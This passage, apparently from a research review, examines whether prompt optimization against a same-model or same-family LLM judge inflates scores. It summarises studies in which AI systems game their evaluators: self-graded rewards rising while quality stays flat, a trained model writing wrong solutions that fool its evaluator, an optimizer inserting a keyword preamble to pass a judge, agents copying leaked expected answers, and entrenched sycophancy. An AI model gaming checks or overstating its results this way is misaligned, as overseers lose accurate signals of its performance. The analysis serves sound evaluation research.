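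Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown the earlier score and attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points, although the texts were the same. Because the score and attempt number appeared together, the design doesn't isolate the effect of the score. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave similar scores whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

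Wrong labels had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 checked labels on marketing messages for which people had determined the correct category. It corrected 21.6% of another model's mistakes when it did not see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. Telling the judge to ignore such information helped on this task, but did not help when the researchers tried it on a numerical score.

Anchoring could explain why GPT-3.5's essay scores stayed high when the human scores fell, but it doesn't explain the initial rise well, because an earlier 5 should have pulled the next score down. The judge may instead have given higher scores because the author followed its advice, as in the essay about the choral speaking team. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low earlier scores, and another model had written all the texts, so their results don't show that a judge inflates the scores of its own work.

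In prompt optimization, a judge that sees how a prompt's predecessor scored could give a good prompt revised from a poor one a lower score than an equally good prompt revised from a better one. This prompt-dependent bias could affect any judge, whether or not it shares weights with the responder.

### Agents that learn from their own verdicts

Some agents adapt without changing their weights, by choosing among strategies or storing past work. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chose among 11 short prompt prefixes, such as an instruction to reason step by step. A judge compared the agent's answer with one written under a fixed prefix, and the agent became more likely to reuse a prefix that won. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to prompt optimization.

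The results are hard to trust. Liu measured whether preferences an agent learned on text tasks persisted when it moved on to tasks about images, and vice versa. A value of 0 means the earlier learning left no trace, and anything above about 0.5 counts as substantial. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average was 1.18 in May 2026, but all eight runs of a repeat in June gave exactly 0. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update to the model. However, runs through a different provider in late June again gave values around 1, and because the runs involve randomness, eight results of exactly 0 could equally be due to a technical fault.

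When DeepSeek's chat model judged its own answers, 97% of runs gave a value of 0. This does not show that self-judging is safe. In a separate test, the agent's preferences were about as concentrated as the paper's random baseline (0.74 against 0.72), and its answers were already 93% accurate, so the judge may have had little evidence to base its judgments on. Liu also warns that the judge may have been unable to tell the strategies apart.

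*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that store their answers with a grade and consult them on later tasks. Only the stored memories change. When the agents graded their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4 mini 54%.

A wrong answer that passes can cause further errors. Suppose an agent with a clean memory gets 40% of tasks wrong, and stores as trustworthy 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The wrong share of its trusted memory is then

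(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 23%.

But the agent now works from a memory that is 23% wrong. In their experiments with database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of wrong memories raised the error rate by about 0.38 points. At that rate, the agent in the example would level off with a memory that is 33% wrong and an error rate of about 53%. An optimizer that copies the responder's highly rated answers into the prompt as examples could start the same cycle.

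The self-graded memory still helped overall. The agent answered 54.0% of the database queries correctly, compared with 52.4% for an agent without a memory. Using evidence other than the agent's own opinion to lower the grades of suspect memories raised accuracy to 56.9%.

The study also bears on the condition that Pan and colleagues left out, because models from another developer regraded Haiku's stored answers. GPT-5.4's errors correlated at 0.31 with the errors in Haiku's own grades, slightly below the 0.36 for Haiku when it was told to be critical. Changing the model therefore removed little of the overlap. Some of this overlap may reflect weak judging, though. Even two graders who guess independently will make correlated errors, because each can only overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones.

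### Training on the model's own verdicts

If the loop also changes the model's weights, scores can become almost unrelated to quality. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure.

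When Llama's own grades served as its reward for one-sentence news summaries, those grades rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, measured quality was about 0.20. The gap between grade and measured quality was 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. The 0.55 gap may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and a decent summary can share few of them. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, since only the source of the reward changed.

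These models could learn to give every answer a high grade. In prompt optimization, the judge can't learn to do this because its weights, and normally its instructions, stay fixed. To inflate the score, the search has to find answers that the judge overrates.

The training experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) is a closer parallel. An evaluator answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but in a much longer run it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A prompt search can shape individual answers far less than training can, so it may never cause such a collapse.

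Self-judged training can also strengthen a habit that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave in a specific way and then trained them further on material the models had largely produced themselves. In some versions, the model rewrote its own draft or scored its own answer. One misbehaviour was *sycophancy*, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The further training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs, compared with 63% for reward hacking and 72% for a broader tendency to give harmful advice.

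The researchers suggest that such training reinforces behaviour that stays the same across situations. Sycophantic answers consistently agreed with and praised the user, whereas reward hacking took many forms. The same results appeared when a separate reward model selected the answers, so sharing weights was not essential. Training a model on its own most likely answers, without scoring or revising them, did not increase sycophancy.

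For the candid but kind assistant, the corresponding risk is a model that habitually flatters as responder and approves of flattery as judge. Prompt optimization can't strengthen that habit through training, but it could favour prompts that bring it out. Africa and Mani's results suggest that the starting model matters. The further training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned versions, which developers would normally use as responders.

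## What happens when prompts are optimized against a same-model or same-family judge?

A clean test would run the same search twice, with the same responder, optimizer and starting prompt. The responder would judge its own answers in one run, and an equally capable model from another family would judge them in the other. Researchers would then score both winning prompts using an answer key or human graders. Published experiments approximate this test. They use one model, or several from one developer, in two or more roles, and then check the result in some other way. How much each experiment shows depends on which errors that second check could detect.

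### One model in every role

Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write the prompts, answer the questions and judge the answers. Their method starts with 20 candidate prompts. In each of 30 rounds, it picks two, favouring strong prompts whose relative ranking is still uncertain, and the judge compares the answers they produce to 25 questions. After rounds 10 and 20, it replaces the ten weakest prompts with rewrites of the leading ones. The method selects the prompt that beats the most others.

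The tasks were 16 sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The search never used the answer key, so scoring against it is an independent check. On 14 of the 16 tasks, the model was more accurate with the winning prompt than with no added instructions. On Web of Lies, which asks whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 94.2%. A loop with one model in every role can therefore produce real improvements.

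Wu and colleagues also picked winners from the same pools of prompts by their accuracy on labelled questions, which shows how much accuracy was lost by relying on Llama's verdicts. On most tasks, the prompt chosen using labels was less than 4 points better. The gap was largest on a task about identifying geometric shapes from drawing commands, where the prompt chosen using labels had 71.2% accuracy and the one chosen using Llama's verdicts had 59.8%. The full loss may be larger, because Llama's verdicts also determined which prompts got rewritten, and the comparison leaves out any good prompts that never entered the pool.

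The failure on the shapes task looks like a lack of competence in the judge. When two prompts led to different answers on that task, Llama picked the correct answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Web of Lies, Llama was right 85% of the time and Claude 99%. With a fixed pool of 20 prompts for the shapes task, the search ended on roughly the sixth to eighth best prompt when it used Llama's verdicts. With a simulated judge that always chose the more accurate prompt, it found the best one by the fourth round.

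Simple self-preference can't explain this, since Llama wrote both answers. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out, because replacing Llama with Claude makes the judge both more capable and unrelated to the model that wrote the answers. A judge from another family that is as bad at shapes as Llama would separate the two effects.

The judge's preferences have more influence when both answers are the same. Llama then compared the reasoning, and in one example it chose an explanation because it was more concise. On most tasks, the more accurate prompt also tended to win these comparisons, but less reliably than when the answers differed. Giving same-answer comparisons less weight often made the search more stable on the tasks where they were noisiest.

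Singhal and colleagues ran a related test with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 judged GPT-4o's answers and rewrote its prompts for nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with or without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 71.3% to 83.9% when GPT-5 couldn't see the answers, and to 87.5% when it could. Three tasks accounted for most of the gap between the two versions. On one of them, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, accuracy was 67.7% without the answers and 81.8% with them, and giving the judge more questions helped only when it could see the answers. GPT-5 got only 72% of this task's questions right. Both versions used labelled validation questions to choose the final prompt, so a search with no labels at all might have done worse.

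How a search uses the verdicts can matter as much as which model gives them. Wu and colleagues also ran the method that Xiang and colleagues proposed, again with Llama in every role. It compares the current prompt with a single rewrite on three questions and keeps whichever wins a majority of three votes. On at least eight of the 16 tasks, its final prompts led to lower accuracy than adding no instructions. Most of those losses were under 2 points, but the loss was 6.4 points on a task about tracking three objects. With the same weights in the same roles, the duelling method did worse than no added instructions on only two tasks. It used 750 comparisons per run, while the method from Xiang and colleagues used 60 votes.

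Xiang and colleagues tried different models in each role, including one run with GPT-4o mini as optimizer, responder and judge. That run differs from their main runs in the optimizer but not the judge, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge that shares the responder's weights distorts the choice of prompt. Changing the judge would be a more relevant test, but it would also change how well the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

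### Re-scoring saved answers

To test open-ended answers, which have no simple key, Wu and colleagues used questions people had typed into Bing, taken from the MS MARCO dataset. Llama again filled every role, including the final scoring of answers from 1 to 5 against a human-written reference. Its final scores could therefore favour the same qualities that had won the duels.

They tested for this with *cross-family re-scoring*, in which judges from other model families score the same saved answers again. They took ten prompts from their own method and ten from Xiang and colleagues' rival method, and re-scored the answers to questions that ask for a description.

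| Judge | Duelling method | Rival method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The duelling method scored higher than its rival under every judge. Llama gave both methods higher scores than any other judge did, exceeding the other judges' average by 0.12 points for the duelling method and 0.09 for the rival. Because these increases are similar, only about 0.03 of the duelling method's 0.18-point lead depends on having Llama as the judge.

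This is good evidence that Llama didn't favour one method over the other, but weaker evidence about self-judging in general, because both methods used Llama's verdicts to select their prompts. If both sets of prompts had drifted towards a style that Llama overrates, both methods' scores would be too high and the lead would hardly change. Re-scoring an unoptimized prompt as well could have revealed such a drift. The new judges also had the reference answers, which left less room for preference than in Llama's judgments during the search.

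A small human check gave a similar result. Ten graduate students compared answers from the two methods on 20 questions without knowing which method had produced each answer. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. However, the check included only questions on which Llama had given the two answers different scores.

### Changing the judge after the search

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include the unoptimized prompt. Four models answered open-ended questions from Swiss law examinations, and each also rewrote its own prompt over six rounds. Either Qwen3 32B or DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and Qwen was the more lenient judge. After the search, the researchers scored the winning prompt and the original prompt on 2,541 new questions, with the judge from the search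 and with the other one.

The table shows how many points each winning prompt gained over the original, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Responder and optimizer | Qwen judged the search: gain under Qwen | Same prompt: gain under DeepSeek | DeepSeek judged the search: gain under DeepSeek | Same prompt: gain under Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
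| Qwen3 32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

In the third row, the same Qwen model filled all three roles, including judge. The new prompt raised the score by 4.20 points when Qwen judged the answers and by 3.50 when DeepSeek, which had no part in the search, judged them. The standard errors of the underlying scores are between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the two gains are hard to tell apart. Qwen also scored its answers under the original prompt about 5 points higher than DeepSeek did, but this difference is present both before and after the search, so it cancels out when the gain is calculated.

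In the table, the average gain for the two Qwen responders rose from 5.5 points under the Qwen judge to 7.8 under DeepSeek, while the average for the two gpt-oss models, which come from OpenAI, fell from 6.0 to 5.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the Qwen judge rewarded its own family's style. One very large value, 12.06, drives the Qwen average, and four responders are too few to rule out a mild family effect, though a strong one would probably have been visible.

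The direction of transfer made a bigger difference. For all four responders, prompts optimized with Qwen as the judge held up better when DeepSeek scored them than prompts optimized with DeepSeek did when Qwen scored them. For three of the responders, DeepSeek scored the prompts from Qwen's search higher than those from its own, so optimizing a prompt against a judge evidently doesn't guarantee the best score from that judge.

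Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' written feedback. Qwen's comments tended to point out what an answer had left out, and the resulting prompts offered flexible structures for a legal analysis. DeepSeek's comments penalized content that did not belong, and the resulting prompts accumulated prohibitions and narrow rules, including one to treat certain oddities in tax law as "unambiguous tax anchors" for general partnerships. The researchers therefore recommend optimizing against a lenient judge. This recommendation is based on two judges, which differ in much more than leniency, and on searches with a single random seed.

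They also tried a stricter target for the Qwen3 32B responder, the lowest score from three judges (GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-V3). The winning prompt gained only 0.79 points on that target, and its score from DeepSeek-V3 alone fell by 0.78 points. Adding outside judges to the search didn't help here, though this is again only one run.

DeepSeek is also a language model, and it used the same marking instructions as Qwen, so both judges could have rewarded tidy answers that misapply the law. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a bias peculiar to Qwen explains the gains, but it doesn't rule out a bias they share.

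### How much the winning score overstates the gain

The gain reported from a search can also be too high because it is based on the best of several noisy scores. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, using only OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 searched a fixed collection of documents and wrote reports with citations. GPT-5.5 rewrote GPT-5.4's two system prompts using GEPA, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini judged the reports. A report with a wrong answer scored 0. Otherwise its score combined four measures: whether the links worked, the sources were relevant, the sources supported the claims, and the citations were numbered correctly.

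On the 24 validation tasks used to choose the winning prompt, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks, which the optimizer never saw and which were not used to choose the prompt, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The validation gain of 0.202 was about 2.6 times the held-out gain of 0.079. Two further runs had validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147, with held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

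Almost half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions and answers that the optimizer had copied in, but the list did not raise the score. Even on the 24 training questions, the new prompt scored only 0.090 higher than the old one, about the same gain as on new topics. The validation tasks also shared no topics with the training tasks, so the list could hardly have raised the validation score.

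Lumer and colleagues think that the gap mostly comes from picking a winner on a small, noisy test. A rough calculation supports them in part. The held-out results imply that the change in a single task's score has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a gain averaged over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.32/√24 = 0.065. Roughly half of that variance comes from the starting prompt's score, which all comparisons share. If the search had produced six equally good rewrites, the luckiest would appear better than it is by about

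1.27 × 0.065/√2 = 0.06,

where 1.27 is the average of the highest of six draws from a standard normal distribution. The gap averaged 0.106 over the three runs. Selection would therefore explain a little over half of it, and with only three runs, chance could explain the rest. A large drop from validation to held-out scores is thus poor evidence that a judge favours its own family.

Held-out tasks don't remove a judge's bias either. The same OpenAI judges scored all 500, so if they overrate something that the new prompt brings out, the 0.079 gain includes that error. The most reassuring evidence comes from a part of the score that doesn't use a judge. It counts a link as working if the cited page exists in the collection, and it rose from 0.827 to 0.913 on 200 held-out tasks. The judges' scores for relevance and support rose by similar amounts, from 0.804 to 0.898 and from 0.527 to 0.622.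 The agent improved at citing real pages, but this doesn't prove that the pages supported its claims more often.

An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, re-scored 12 of the held-out tasks. The OpenAI judges were usually more lenient when the two disagreed, but Claude found a larger gain on the same tasks (0.129 compared with 0.069). With 12 tasks, the standard error is about 0.09, so Claude's result is consistent with the OpenAI judges having been too harsh on the new prompt, but also with no gain at all.

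One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of a claim and its cited source without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude each agreed with the labels 80% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. In seven of its nine errors, GPT-5.4 mini was too lenient and accepted a source that was on topic but didn't support the specific claim. This leniency affects the choice of prompt only if one prompt produces more of these near misses than another, which an overall agreement rate can't show.

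### Itemized feedback

The optimizer in this loop normally received a score for each measure and the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. Lumer and colleagues also ran searches that gave it only a single number. They ran each version twice and scored the winning prompts on 120 held-out tasks. The average score rose by 0.075 with itemized feedback and fell by 0.021 with a single number.

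They say the itemized feedback caused the improvement. This is plausible, because an optimizer told that a source failed to support a claim can add a rule about checking sources, while one given only a score of 0.61 has nothing specific to fix. The negative figure is much less certain. One of the two single-number searches found no improvement and kept the original prompt, so the average implies a loss of about 0.04 in the other, which is about 1.4 standard errors from zero on 120 tasks. The result suggests that a single number is less useful, but not that it makes prompts worse.

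Finer scoring made little difference. A coarse three-level score gave a gain of 0.079. Scoring everything three times gave 0.059 and made the two runs more alike, which fits the earlier point that repeating a verdict removes only noise.

More detailed feedback from a related judge could teach an optimizer more about the judge's preferences as well as about the task. This experiment would miss that problem because judges from the same family scored the held-out tasks by the same criteria. Any gain from matching their preferences would have counted as real improvement.

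### Prompts that suit the scorer

A program can verify some instructions exactly, which makes it easier to see whether a judge-guided search helps. Singhal and colleagues took 148 prompts that contained such instructions and that GPT-4o sometimes failed. GPT-5 compared GPT-4o's answers and rewrote the losing prompt in the same conversation, so the judge and the optimizer shared context as well as weights. After the search, GPT-4o followed every instruction in all 20 test answers for 82.4% of the optimized prompts.

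They also replaced GPT-5 in both roles with other models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 82.4%, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 in that test. The margin of error is about 6 points, so this difference gives no sign that GPT-4o does better or worse with a judge from its own family. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, reached 75.0% and 72.3%. Because gpt-oss-120b is also from OpenAI, ability seems to explain the differences better than family does.

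The program can't detect prompt hacking, the addition of constraints that nobody asked for. Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for it:

| Prompts | Flagged as hacks |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% |
| Their method | 37% |
| Their method, with an instruction to make minimal changes | 31% |
| TextGrad | 86% |

The first row roughly shows how often GPT-4.1 flags prompts without hacks. If it catches every hack and wrongly flags 12.8% of the rest, the true rate for the standard method is (37 − 12.8)/(100 − 12.8) = 28%, and TextGrad's is 84%. This correction assumes false alarms are equally common in all groups, but TextGrad's prompts were on average almost 15 times as long as the originals, and a judge may flag long prompts more often. No people checked the flags, and GPT-4.1 belongs to the same family as the other models, so the difference between the methods is more trustworthy than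 either rate.

TextGrad also used GPT-5 to criticize answers and rewrite prompts, so the large difference in flagged hacks can't come from which model did the rewriting. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers leads to more cautious edits than criticizing one, and that changes build up less when a method rewrites only the losing prompt. The instruction to make minimal changes reduced hacking further, but the share of prompts that passed all 20 tests fell to 75.7%.

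The starkest reported case of a prompt fitting its judge comes from the production system mentioned earlier, where the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this happened during months of prompt optimization for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one compliance task, a judge compared the agent's explanation of a faulty clause with a human reviewer's. The optimizer detected that the judge checked for certain terms, and it instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a set preamble full of them.

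Wahi gives no figures for that precision and doesn't say how many cases the percentages cover. The two percentages are unlikely to describe the same cases from a single compliance task, because each task had fewer than 20 cases. At that size, 23.1% has to be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% has to be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Wahi may have pooled several tasks, or the set of explanations that counted may have changed between the two measurements.

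The starting pass rate may also have been too low. Wahi reports that a judge of this kind failed correct explanations for using the wrong words. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, the reviewer's was that it was the wrong type of contract, and the judge failed the agent. If many of the original failures were like this, the preamble could have brought the pass rate closer to the true share of correct explanations without improving any of them, and 80.0% might not be a large overstatement.

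This is a field report by a single author, based on single runs. All the models came from one developer's family, so it can't show whether the same vocabulary would have fooled a judge from another developer. Wahi also reports a more encouraging run on 100 contracts, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and by 10.5 on held-out ones. The held-out gain is two contracts out of 19, and a same-family judge decided which contracts passed.

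Some of the worst failures in Wahi's systems came from leaked answers and incorrect labels rather than a judge's taste. In early tests, agents with access to files found saved results from previous runs and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set of contracts, but only 68.1% once Wahi removed their access. In another case, a faulty data pipeline labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as an error because of the label, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

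## What does sharing weights change when the score comes from outside the model?

The faulty labels and leaked answers in Wahi's systems show that a score can misdirect a search even when no judge prefers its own text. But if the score comes from an answer key, a set of tests or a separate reward model, self-preference cannot bias it.

When the score comes from outside the model, shared weights can affect only the search for prompts. The search has two steps. In diagnosis, the optimizer reads the failed answers and decides what went wrong, and in proposal, it thinks of new prompts to try. A wrong diagnosis may waste a trial, but whether the resulting prompt stays still depends on the outside score.

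### One model in both roles, scored from outside

GEPA's original experiments seem to have used the same model as responder and optimizer. In each round, the responder attempts three training tasks. The optimizer then receives the scores, the responder's reasoning and, where possible, an explanation of each score, such as a list of the instructions that an answer failed to follow. Agrawal and colleagues call this use of feedback reflection. They name no separate model for it and say that each set of prompts was optimized for a model using that same model, so Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini apparently each reflected on their own failures.

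The table shows scores on test questions that played no part in the search, before and after optimization.

| Benchmark | Feedback to the optimizer | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | Relevant articles still missing | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | Articles found and still missing | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
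| IFBench (precise instructions) | Instructions followed and broken | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking personal data) | Scores for quality and for leaks | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Based on answer labels | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | Based on answer labels | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Average | | 45.2 → 54.9 | 53.0 → 65.2 |

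Every score rose, although some of the smaller gains could be chance. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems, which each model attempted five times. PUPA is a less clear case of an outside score, because the quality of an open-ended reply can't be checked against an answer key. Even without PUPA, the results show that a model can improve its own prompts considerably when it doesn't score its own work. Qwen gained an average of 9.6 points with GEPA and 3.7 with GRPO, a training method that changes the model's weights, although GRPO did better on AIME. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at the tasks per benchmark, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

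One of the HotpotQA prompts shows a successful diagnosis. The responder had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first query's results. The original prompt told it to produce a query from the question and the summary. GPT-4.1 mini's optimized prompt told the responder to avoid paraphrasing the question and to look for what was missing. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region. The feedback had listed the articles the responder failed to find, but the optimizer had to work out the general rule itself.

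Which prompt was revised next also made a large difference. GEPA keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one validation task, and is more likely to revise those that score best on many. On four of the benchmarks, this method raised Qwen's average by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score raised it by only 6.1 points, and lowered the IFBench score from 36.9 to 30.4. The weights and the scoring were the same in both versions, so a poor result from a model that optimizes for itself may be due more to the search method than to shared weights.

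### When the outside score rewards the wrong thing

A score that doesn't depend on the model's preferences can still reward the wrong behaviour. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both optimizer and responder, with TextGrad as the optimization method. They trained on 100 harmful requests for 50 steps and used 300 others to test how often the responder complied. They used a separate classifier and some simple rules to determine whether an answer was harmful. They varied only the reward model score given to the optimizer.

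| Score used for optimization | Compliance at the start | Highest compliance at any later step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| A second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.) The helpfulness and correctness scores came from the same reward model, but optimizing for them had opposite effects. When Zhao and colleagues optimized for helpfulness, GPT-4.1 revised the prompt after the first batch to put safety first, although they hadn't asked it to. They suggest that the helpfulness score also rewards harmlessness, whereas the other two measure something closer to pure usefulness. GPT-4.1's safety training may have contributed to that first revision, but it can't explain the difference between the rows, because GPT-4.1 was the optimizer in all of them.

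Taking the highest value from 50 steps would slightly raise the measured change even if nothing had changed. But with 300 test requests, luck is very unlikely to explain an 18-point increase, and the upward bias makes the fall under the helpfulness score more convincing. Zhao and colleagues also found that tampering with the feedback could make the optimized prompts much less safe, so the developer needs to trust whoever controls an outside score.

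These results don't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the researchers tried no other optimizer model, although they did try a second optimization method for one of the tampering tests. An optimizer from another company might have optimized for the correctness score to the same extent, or it might have refused to write prompts that encouraged compliance.

A score that measures the right thing can also mislead if the cases used to select prompts differ from those the prompts later face. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of GEPA that merges parts of different successful prompts. For Qwen, its final IFBench prompts scored 28.2 on the test, while the unoptimized ones scored 36.9. The test used kinds of instructions that did not appear in the training or validation data, so the final prompts may have suited only the kinds used to select them.

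### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

Research on self-correction seems to suggest that a model would be bad at diagnosing its own failures. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct a mistake in their own output with how well they correct the same mistake from someone else, such as a user. It calls the difference the self-correction blind spot. A blind-spot rate of zero would mean that the source of the mistake made no difference. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models.

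The same model can correct the mistake when it comes from outside, so most of these failures don't come from a lack of knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake also reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. *Self-Correction Bench* links the problem to words like "Wait", "But" and "However", which often introduce a correction. On one set of mathematics problems, models used almost three times as many of these words when the mistake came from outside as when it was their own. Models that saw few corrections during training rarely use such words after their own mistakes.

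However, the blind spot depends on where the mistake appears. An optimizer usually reads the responder's answers in a fresh call, as material given to it for review, rather than continuing its own answer. This is closer to the condition in which models corrected mistakes well, even though the same weights wrote the answers. The blind spot is a more direct concern if a developer asks the responder, in the same chat, to explain what was wrong with its last reply and then rewrite its own instructions. The benchmark tests how well models correct answers, not prompts, so applying it to either setup is an inference.

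An outside score also removes part of the problem, because an optimizer that receives a score of 0 doesn't have to detect that the answer is wrong. It only has to explain why, though gaps in knowledge that it shares with the responder can still get in the way. Suppose both would date the treaty from the earlier example to 1648, but the label is 1658. The optimizer can correct that one answer by copying the year into the prompt, but it may not identify that the responder should have consulted the document, which would correct many other answers too.

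The developer can supply some of the diagnosis as well as the score. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use written explanations from human graders, and GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends adding to each training example an explanation of why its label is correct. An explanation such as "the date is in the second paragraph of the supplied document" leaves the optimizer with much less to infer.

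### How much the diagnosis matters

TextGrad, the method in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, takes its name from an analogy with training. When a neural network learns, a gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses written advice instead, which it produces in steps:

1. The optimizer says how the answer should change to get a better evaluation.
2. It says how the prompt should change so that the responder would give such an answer.
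3. It rewrites the prompt accordingly.

If this advice worked like a gradient, false information about the right answers should lead to worse prompts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. The tasks were expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and a harder version of the Web of Lies puzzles. In some runs, they gave the optimizer wrong answers labelled as correct.

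The false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Six had only five runs per version and would probably have missed even a large effect. The other six had 30 runs per version and about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so smaller losses remain possible. Leaving out the correct answers did reduce accuracy on the puzzles when every rewrite replaced the previous prompt. On the other two tasks, Claude wrote significantly better prompts when asked just to improve the original, without seeing any questions or answers.

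Melcer and colleagues conclude that the optimizer mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish, and rarely learns from a particular question. If so, much of a new prompt comes from the model's existing assumptions about what makes a good prompt. Shared weights would then matter less for diagnosis than the optimizer's step-by-step procedure suggests, and more for which prompts it generates.

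False labels might do more harm when they also decide which prompt to keep. They significantly reduced accuracy in one of six such comparisons, on the arithmetic task. This is weak evidence, because each version had only five runs and the result only just passed the significance threshold.

A wrong diagnosis can raise a score that comes from outside the model. In the Web of Lies task, the responder had to say whether each of three people was telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer was "unknown". In one run, Claude answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. Another Claude call, acting as critic without the answer key, claimed that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The optimizer then wrote into the prompt that these puzzles always have definite answers. This was false, but it improved accuracy because Claude answered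 "unknown" too often and that answer was rarely correct.

A constructed example shows how such a rule can raise the score. Suppose 90 of 100 puzzles have definite answers and 10 don't. With the old prompt, the responder solves 60 of the 90 and says "unknown" to everything else, so it gets 70 right. With the new prompt, it never says "unknown" and solves 80 of the 90, so it gets 80 right. If half the puzzles had no definite answer, the same behaviour would score about 83% with the old prompt and 44% with the new one. The new prompt scores higher on the original set because that set has too few of the cases the false rule gets wrong, even though the answer key is accurate and no judge is biased.

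When the optimizer worked directly from the labels, its diagnosis had to account for puzzles whose correct answer was "unknown". It typically wrote softer rules, such as trying several approaches before giving up. These rules described the task more accurately, but the responder often followed them only partly and still gave up early.

Melcer and colleagues also examined how a validation score helps on these puzzles. When the optimizer wrote one new prompt per round and kept it only if it beat the current one, results were not significantly better than when every rewrite was accepted. Results were significantly better when it wrote five prompts per round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. The benefit therefore seems to come more from choosing among several proposals than from rejecting bad ones. An optimizer that shares the responder's habits could reduce this benefit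 if its proposals were all alike, but any optimizer with narrow habits would have the same problem.

### Does a model write better prompts for itself?

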